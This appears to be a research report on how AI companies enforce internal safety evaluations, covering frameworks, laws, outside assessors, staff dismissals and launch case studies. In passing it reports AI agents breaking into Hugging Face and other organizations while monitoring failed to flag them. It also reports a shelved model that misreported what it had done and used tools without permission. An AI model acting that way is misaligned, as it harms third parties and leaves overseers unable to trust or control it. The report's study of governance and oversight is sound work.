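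Even full compliance might not achieve much. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. On this view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgment under heavy pressure to continue, and the safety case could become a stamp of approval. thezvi shares some of this doubt but thinks the full procedure would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where it is. Westover's objection is weaker against parts of the procedure that don't depend on the whole argument, such as pausing after an ignored alert, which is useful even if the safety case is unconvincing.

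### OpenAI's rules for deployment

The main change to deployment since the summer is the safety review between stages that OpenAI announced in November. The company says its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that recommends safeguards. This wording leaves it unclear whether every model goes before the group or only the difficult ones. Depending on which it is, a team could need either a meeting with colleagues or a formal submission to company leaders.

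OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains more of the legal detail. In its May 28 announcement, OpenAI (2026) explains that this document shows how the company meets new laws, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for its own practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

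Before deployment, these models go through a set of automated tests with scores fixed in advance, and OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company treats the result of any single elicitation round as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff must also write down why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A later team can then check a new checkpoint against those conditions. For updated models, OpenAI allows lighter tests "from time to time" at suitable moments, so someone could decide that a checkpoint is too minor to test.

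The framework contains little about employees themselves. It lists employee escalation, automated monitoring and customer complaints among the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident. Staff receive regular training, but the clause appears under insider threats, so it seems to concern security rather than evaluation. OpenAI promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews, an assessment of the framework at least once a year, and, under the European rules, a plan to correct any non-adherence it finds.

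The Safety Advisory Group, executives and department heads such as the chief information security officer can propose changes to OpenAI's framework. Engineers who run the tests aren't listed, although they would be the first to know that a required test no longer works. The framework doesn't mention a whistleblower channel, which OpenAI describes in a separate policy on raising concerns. It also mentions no reward for complying and no penalty for an employee who evades a test.

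### Other companies

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve deployment decisions. Staff can report possible non-compliance to the officer anonymously, or go to the board if the report concerns the officer. Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, investigate what they report, correct substantiated breaches, and tell the board about those that create material risk. The policy also bars employment agreements that stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

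These clauses let an engineer report a colleague who labels a new checkpoint a minor variant to avoid evaluation, or a manager who orders her to do so. The weak point is that the same officer approves deployments and receives complaints about how the company made those decisions. Employees can also report to the board, but this helps only if they believe the board will act.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 lets employees report concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation, through the company's ordinary channels. Executive officers responsible for AI governance decide on deployment, and internal auditors can examine the process. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same month has internal councils approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, commits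 the company to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk it cannot reduce, and leaves release decisions to senior staff. The Google DeepMind and Meta policies mostly cover thresholds and decisions, with little on how to get engineers to test well.

| Company and date of policy | Education | Participation | Incentives | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May–November 2026 | Regular staff training, under security; incident updates | Dissent reports | Safety in senior leaders' performance reviews | Vetoes, automatic pause, reviews between stages |
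| Anthropic, May 2025 | Summaries of test reports for staff | Internal teams comment on test reports | Silent | Approval by a responsible officer; anonymous reporting; investigation of breaches |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Approval by internal councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Senior approval; halt at critical risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Executive approval; internal audit; anonymous reporting |

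Companies revise these policies often, so the table compares documents from different dates. Anthropic, for example, replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026. OpenAI's row looks fuller partly because it draws on several later documents, including guidelines that cover only training.

A company may also use a method that it leaves out of its policy. Microsoft has tied pay and performance reviews to security across the company without mentioning this in its frontier policy. The four gaps in the incentives column still matter if Holmstrom and Milgrom are right about launch bonuses. A company can have a strict approval process and still promote the engineers who ship first, and nobody could learn this from the published policies.

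### How the law reaches employees

AI laws place duties on the company, which has to pass them on to its staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes the internal governance for implementing it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. An engineer who skips a test required by the framework could therefore put her employer in breach of the law, though she wouldn't have to pay the penalty herself.

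This gives the legal department a reason to care about test logs. It may also encourage companies to word their commitments cautiously, because promising less lowers the risk of a breach. OpenAI's May framework, which serves as its SB 53 document, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and that the company "may solicit" outside expertise. The more demanding provisions, for dissent reports and individual vetoes, are in separate guidelines that OpenAI describes as provisional. There are innocent reasons for the separation, since the guidelines came four months later and are still changing. But an employee who sees a run proceed without a dissent report would probably struggle to show a breach of SB 53.

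SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities, or someone in the company with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates should ease the common fear that reports made through such channels are ignored.

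The definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator plainly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the serving system and notices that a checkpoint went live without its tests might not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law. A company could easily open its reporting channel to all technical staff, who are often the first to notice a skipped step.

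Companies can sign the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Signatories must define who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risk, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. They also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The *Code*'s examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for the people who assess risk, freedom to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns. It also lists yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

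The list includes incentives, which four of the five companies in the table don't mention. But the *Code* presents these items as examples of a healthy culture, so a signatory can choose among them. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches its obligations under the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, 3% of turnover is far more than California's $1 million. Proving that a company has a poor risk culture would be much harder than proving that it failed to publish a document.

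OpenAI's May framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the *Code*, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco might have to supply test results to satisfy a board in Dublin that has no part in deciding her promotion or her deadlines. The framework doesn't describe how that board would find out if she had done the test badly.

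New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under Becker's model, a fine of this size would have little effect on its own. A company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year could treat it as a small cost of launching on time, unless an investigation also damaged its reputation or its relations with regulators.

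The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that the companies promised to "self-police" AI development. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, an employee whose company ignores it can point to a broken promise but can't rely on it as law. It may still help a safety team get money and staff for an audit that the chief executive has publicly agreed to.

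### Outside reviews of compliance

An outside auditor could check whether employees follow the rules as well as whether a model is dangerous. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks they identify are the risk of leaking sensitive information, the cost, and possible damage to the company's reputation. They describe versions from minimal to comprehensive, so a company could start with a narrow review and expand it.

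Anthropic's 2025 policy included a review, roughly once a year, that covered only whether the company had followed its main procedures. This narrow scope makes the work manageable, because a reviewer can confirm that a report reached the responsible officer before launch without judging the biology in it. But the reviewer would miss a weak test that staff filed correctly and on time.

The assessors whom OpenAI agreed to embed in November 2026 have deeper technical access but a different task. thezvi describes the work of the four groups. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests missed. Transluce, which studies AI behavior, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's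 alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will help with monitoring and debugging, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR asked to analyze internal incidents but didn't get that in the first phase. Transluce comes closest to checking the quality part of compliance, because it will look for weak evaluations. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a second assessment, planned for early 2027, should include information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would touch on the last part of compliance, acting on the result.

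On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to admit evaluators with the same access as employees. The assessors in OpenAI's program have no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily discussion takes place, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The company presents the program as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which may be true, since the accord is a separate promise from Altman's pledge.

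### Whether staff will talk to reviewers

A reviewer who wants to know how hard an engineer tried to elicit a capability has to ask the engineer or a colleague, who might not answer freely. An engineer who admits that her team cut a test short may embarrass her manager and harm her own prospects. She may also write less down once she knows outsiders will read it, which would deprive her colleagues of useful warnings. Reviews could then make the records look better while the company learns less about its problems.

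OpenAI's publication rules add to this worry because Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee may therefore expect her employer to examine what she said before anyone outside reads it. The rule also protects the company from rumors and errors, which are a fair concern when an assessor hears only one side of a dispute.

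In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case program. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three write that OpenAI was still developing its policies on such work at the time. They argue that if conduct that is normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

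OpenAI disputes this. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which the company says that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. An outsider can't settle the dispute from these statements. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they don't know exactly what their colleague did wrong.

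Supporters of outside review respond that reviewers can rely on records, such as checkpoints, test transcripts and the times of approvals, which an anxious employee can't soften in conversation. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a finding, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so refusing has some disadvantage for OpenAI. Apollo can also object to a redaction in its report by explaining what the missing evidence would have let readers judge. OpenAI is not allowed to demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

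These answers work best for missing and late tests. They are weaker for careless elicitation, which reviewers most need employees to explain. Confidential interviews or the anonymous surveys in the EU *Code* seem more promising for that. A survey of forty engineers can show that many feel pressed to shorten tests without exposing any one of them, provided the company doesn't break down the answers by team. It won't identify the test in question, so the reviewer would still have to find it in the records.

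Korbak and his co-authors also ask for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organizations. An engineer can't follow a disclosure rule she doesn't know. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, which could then discipline someone for a real leak with less risk that everyone else stops talking to the assessors.

### Practice and the written rule

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw safety reports for 12 of its frontier model launches. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture falls short of the care needed "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws".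 OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's is the strong opinion of one former employee, but few people have seen more of how the company applies its rules to launches.

Companies bound by the same clause can operate very differently. An unused veto might mean that teams bring only sound safety cases to the reviewers, or that the reviewers don't dare to stop an important run. A reporting channel that receives no reports might reflect good conduct or fear of reporting. A dissent report could be written by a skeptical expert in three days or by a friend of the team in twenty minutes, and a reader couldn't tell which from the fact that the report exists.

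## Cases from AI companies

Since 2022, reporters, former employees and the companies themselves have described several launches in which a safety evaluation was too short, came late or lacked the required approval, and fewer cases in which a company held a model back. Most of the cases come from OpenAI, perhaps because it releases many models and many of its safety staff have left and spoken to the press. The cases allow a rough test of whether managers, rather than engineers, cause most failures.

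### Missing approvals

In 2022, major releases of OpenAI's models needed approval from a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. That year Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, although the board hadn't reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who had heard about the test from others, told The New York Times about it in 2024. Microsoft's spokesman first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had approved it only afterward. Kokotajlo had given up equity in OpenAI to be free to criticize it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

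OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in the hallway after a board meeting, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The joint board was a form of enforcement, but evidently nothing technical stopped Microsoft from giving users the model without asking. It isn't public whether the people who ran the test knew they needed approval. The test was an override if Microsoft's managers knew and went ahead, but closer to evasion if a product team just didn't submit it.

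In 2023, a dispute arose at OpenAI over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint board's review. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it didn't. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. Altman may have misunderstood something he was told, and the exchange doesn't establish whether the model needed the review. But a senior executive could apparently declare a model exempt by word of mouth, which is a weakness in the review process. Any company could make Murati's check routine by requiring exemptions in writing.

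OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Its complaints went well beyond safety, but they included "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, as quoted in *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026). Altman returned five days later, after 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign. A later investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, and according to Tech Brew, the investigation produced no written report. The board used the strongest sanction it had against an executive, but the staff whose work it oversaw sided with him.

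### Shortened tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the first major release under its new framework for catastrophic risks. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the required tests into about a week. One anonymous source, also quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, complained that the company "planned the launch after-party" before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

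Both accounts may be true. The testers did the evaluations, and the company could say it had followed its process because the framework didn't specify how many days a proper evaluation needed. If there was a failure, it was in the quality of the evaluations, which the testers had to finish by a launch date that management had chosen.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the shorter schedule had become normal. Its sources said that staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months, and that some testers of the model o3 had less than a week. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and a person who worked on those tests said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI attributed much of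 the time saved to automated tests. A script that does in an hour what used to take an engineer three days reduces friction without losing anything. But automation mostly speeds up tests that have already been designed, and unexpected capabilities take time to find.

When Heidecke left in July 2026, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened as a result, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The safety teams now report to a vice president of research and safety. This may give safety work an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, as Chen said it would, but it also puts the safety teams inside the organization that builds the models, whereas Barkett and colleagues recommend a separate reporting line.

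Safety staff at OpenAI have also complained about computing power. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling more capable future systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The company broke a promise about research rather than skipping an evaluation, but elicitation also needs computing power, and engineers can't make up for a missing allocation by being conscientious.

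### Late tests and late documents

In October 2024, Anthropic reported much smaller failures of its own in a review of its first year under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company said it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It had also not made clear where staff should record changes to the planned tests, and some evaluations had lacked standard elicitation techniques that might have raised the scores slightly. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were far from the thresholds, and said it had used the extra three days to improve the tests.

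Compliance failed here on timing and quality, but apparently not because anyone evaded or overrode the requirements. The staff did the work under a procedure that was partly unclear. Anthropic's remedy was to make the policy more flexible and track compliance better. Readers have only the company's word that the shortfalls didn't matter, though a company that wanted to hide something probably wouldn't have disclosed a three-day delay that reporters were unlikely to find.

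Google and xAI each released a model weeks before publishing its safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later, although it had promised to publish reports on its significant new models. The company said the release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized xAI. An outside safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

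If Google and xAI were right, they ran the tests on time but published the evidence late. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had been tested. Management presumably decided to launch first, since publishing a safety report isn't up to an individual engineer. A company can also postpone a duty by labeling a model "experimental", as Google did, or by calling a checkpoint a minor variant.

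### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees say OpenAI added no security measures.

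The New York Times saw the messages, so this case doesn't depend only on people's memories. However, the employees are anonymous, and the newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He also said OpenAI recognized "a need to move faster" in improving its security and had slowed some development. In the passages quoted, he doesn't deny that the exchange took place.

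There is no public evidence that the executives broke a written rule. The staff had asked for a stronger safeguard and management refused, so the evaluation went ahead on schedule without the monitoring the staff thought it needed. The staff participated to some extent, because they pointed out the flaw, but they had no authority to act on it. Their emails would have had more force if there had been a deadline for answering such warnings, or a right to pause the test until someone answered.

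The two employees' concern about monitoring turned out to be relevant. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that OpenAI "intentionally" left safeguards off during the test that led to the breach, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Removing a model's refusals helps testers measure what it can do, but that is not a good reason to leave it unmonitored, and better monitoring needn't weaken the test. Still, nobody has shown that the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught these agents.

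KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents similar to OpenAI's at three competitors. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced that its model Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. An evaluation can therefore elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly and still be unsafe to run, and a gate that checks only scores would miss that danger.

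The employees' experience also fits a longer history of complaints at OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five unnamed people who say that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some thought that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One of the sources said that in August 2026, after the breach, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If that's right, OpenAI already had engineers it could assign to security but didn't reassign them until after the breach.

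### Models that companies held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who had taken over from Heidecke, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and management acted on them. By the company's own account, all four parts of compliance seem to have worked.

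The decision was probably easier than it would have been for a flagship model. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a strong product, and thezvi quotes the Journal's report that the company hoped to reuse the same base model for further training. OpenAI had also just paused other training after a security failure and was under heavy public scrutiny. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. A model that deceives its users is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if evaluators objected to a model that customers wanted. Still, the researchers found a problem before launch, and OpenAI stopped the launch.

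Anthropic paused releases two months later, though no failed test had prompted it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back the general release of new advanced models and had moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays costly and said no particular incident had caused them. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so shareholders would now bear some of the cost.

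The announcement also addressed the staff shortages that can delay safety work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of staff from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was raising the number to well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it hadn't made enough progress by January. Amodei wants laws that would slow his competitors, which gives him a reason to make the sacrifice look large. But a six-week delay is easy to check, and it gives engineers more time, which a training course wouldn't do.

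### Employees who objected

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. In his *Atlantic* essay, he argues that the company's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) includes OpenAI's response that it continues to improve its safety measures. The two positions are compatible, since the method Robinson objects to also involves improving safety measures after each failure.

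Robinson's experience is a useful test of participation, because his part in the framework and the launch safety reports had given him about as much say as an employee below the executives could expect. Tom's Hardware reports that he nevertheless found it next to impossible to change the company's thinking from inside at the speed it was moving. Unlike an anonymous source, Robinson speaks on the record and risks his reputation. But his essay is mostly about how the company thinks, and the incidents he cites, such as the Hugging Face breach, were already public, so it adds an informed judgment more than a new case.

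The dismissals of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni are harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's investigators looked for the source of the leak and suspected the three of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR analyze the Hugging Face breach. They asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company dismissed all three.

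The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. Korbak says he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared with him. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it.

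OpenAI says the three researchers broke its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's public statement, which refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter describes but doesn't say what it was. OpenAI also says that using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers' account is specific enough to challenge. An employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, but without them outsiders can't assess the most serious part of OpenAI's account.

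This affair bears on safety evaluation, although no one has said that an evaluation was skipped. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR would get too little access to investigate the breach, while the vice president in charge of safety wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and a second group, Redwood Research, got six days. She also quotes a lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who explains that California's whistleblower protections don't cover employees who go to private groups or the press. An engineer who wants to tell an outside evaluator about a weak test therefore depends on her employer's permission.

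OpenAI used investigators, phone searches and dismissal to enforce its confidentiality rules. None of the cases above includes a known penalty for a manager who shortened a test or launched without approval. If engineers judge what a company takes seriously by what it punishes, they will learn to protect secrets sooner than they learn to be careful when eliciting a model's capabilities.

Employees have more power when they act together. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes a staff revolt, based on leaked Slack messages. The president, Greg Brockman, had pledged $50 million to a political group that opposes AI regulation. He withheld the second half after engineers and researchers protested, some of them warning that colleagues would leave for Anthropic. These details come from an Arabic summary, Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"..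 رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026). The dispute had nothing to do with safety procedure. But along with the letter that brought Altman back in 2023, it shows that OpenAI's leaders give way when enough skilled staff might leave, a threat that two worried employees writing emails about monitoring couldn't make.

### Who made the decisions

| Case | What failed | Who decided | Type | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
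| Bing test in India, 2022 | Approval before use | Microsoft; individuals unknown | Override or evasion | Enforcement present but bypassed |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Disputed approval | Altman, by Murati's account | Possible override | Enforcement present but contested |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Quality, allegedly | OpenAI management | Schedule pressure | Enforcement present, with no minimum time |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Quality, allegedly | OpenAI management | Schedule pressure | Automation cut friction |
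| Anthropic's late tests, disclosed 2024 | Timing and quality | No single decision known | Unclear procedure | Internal review found the lapse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Timing of the public report | Google | Publication decision | Enforcement absent |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Timing of the public report | xAI | Publication decision | Enforcement absent |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Quality | OpenAI executives | Warning refused | Participation defeated |
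| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Nothing known | OpenAI management | Gate held | Participation and enforcement worked |
| Anthropic's pause, 2026 | Nothing known | Anthropic management | Voluntary delay | Staff and time added |

Management seems to have caused seven of the eight failures in the table. Those seven include the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which may not have been a failure, and three cases in which nobody outside the company knows who gave the order. No case clearly involves an engineer avoiding an evaluation she was supposed to do. On this evidence, more training or better bonuses for engineers would have prevented very few of these failures.

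Strict overrides are rarer, however. The Bing test is the only case in which a model clearly went to users without a required approval, and even there the managers may not have known. In the cases of shortened testing, managers could set a tight schedule without breaking any published rule. A minimum testing period would change that. If the rule required ten days and the launch date left only four, somebody senior would have to sign an exception, which would put the override on record under that person's name.

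The count probably exaggerates management's share, because evasion by engineers could be common and still be missing from the table. An executive who refuses extra monitoring leaves an email that an unhappy employee can show to a reporter. An engineer who tries three weak prompts instead of thirty strong ones leaves no such record and is unlikely to disclose it herself, and her colleagues may never notice.

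Anonymous sources create another bias, because people who talk to the press about their employer are usually unhappy with it. Employees who thought a week was enough to test GPT-4o had little reason to contact a reporter. Companies also publish what suits them. OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but Nolan reports that the company apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site and didn't disclose it until independent researchers found out.

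The failure rate of these evaluations can't be calculated from the public record, because nobody counts the ones that went as required and some failures may never become public. If the companies ran 400 evaluations in these years and the only failures were 8 that became public, the rate would be 2%. If another 72 failures stayed private, it would be 20%.

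## What engineers and researchers say in interviews and surveys

Weak safety tests leave little evidence for reporters to find, so researchers who want to know why engineers run them have to ask the engineers or their colleagues. Interview studies of the staff who run dangerous-capability tests at the leading AI companies are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from software engineers, scientists considering jobs in industry, and people who work on "responsible AI", meaning the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI products. Responsible-AI staff face launch deadlines much like those at frontier companies. But many engineers would probably take a model that could help someone make a pathogen more seriously than a biased product feature, so these studies may understate how willing engineers are to test for dangerous capabilities.

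### What software engineers want from work

*Motivation in Software Engineering* (Beecham, Baddoo and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 92 papers from 1980 to mid-2006, 62 of them on what makes software engineers more or less productive. The most common motive, in 20 papers, was identifying with the task, which includes having clear goals, knowing what the task is for, and producing a recognizable piece of good work. Participation appeared in 16 papers, career prospects in 15, and pay and other rewards in 14, so engineers evidently care about more than interesting problems.

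The counts show how often researchers reported a motive, but an often-reported motive may still be weak. Of the empirical studies, 94% used questionnaires, and a motive listed on most questionnaires will turn up often in the results.

The table lists nine of the motives with the number of papers for each. The last two columns are inferences about safety evaluations, which Beecham and colleagues didn't study.

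| Motive | Papers | How an evaluation can serve it | How an evaluation can thwart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying with the task | 20 | It has a clear purpose, if someone explains it | Another team owns the test and its result |
| Participation | 16 | Engineers can help design tests | The requirement arrives finished |
| Career prospects | 15 | Evaluation can become a specialty | It takes time from work that wins promotion |
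| Pay and other rewards | 14 | A company can reward good testing | A delay may cost a launch bonus |
| Variety | 14 | It poses unfamiliar problems | Late changes mean repeating the same tests |
| Recognition | 12 | Finding a serious flaw can earn credit | Colleagues may blame the finder for the delay |
| Technical challenge | 11 | Elicitation is difficult and open-ended | Records and reruns are routine |
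| Autonomy | 9 | Engineers can choose their methods | They can't waive the gate |
| Making a contribution | 6 | It may prevent serious harm | It holds back a product they think is useful |

Much of the last column depends on how a company organizes the work. Elicitation is a form of problem solving, which engineers tend to like, while rerunning old tests on a new checkpoint is more like software maintenance. Maintenance was the only stage of the software life cycle that Beecham and colleagues found listed as demotivating. Two papers listed it that way, although it motivated engineers under some conditions. A company could therefore automate the reruns to give its engineers more time to work out what the model can do.

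The most frequent complaint, mentioned in nine papers, was poor working conditions, including a lack of staff or resources. Four papers mentioned unrealistic goals or "phoney deadlines", and three mentioned the lack of accomplishment that comes from producing poor software. A manager who allows two days for a ten-day test gives engineers all of these reasons to dislike evaluation. They may then put less effort into the next test, even if they have enough time for it.

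Papers disagreed about whether software engineers differ from other workers. Among those that addressed the question, 54% found that they do, 24% found that they don't, and 22% found that it depends on the context. It is therefore reasonable to use evidence about other employees, with some caution. A bigger problem is that none of the outcomes Beecham and colleagues list is about following a required procedure. Twelve papers linked motivation to staying in a job and five linked it to productivity, but motivation might make an engineer quicker to ship the product without making them more likely to complete a safety evaluation.

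### Freedom to publish

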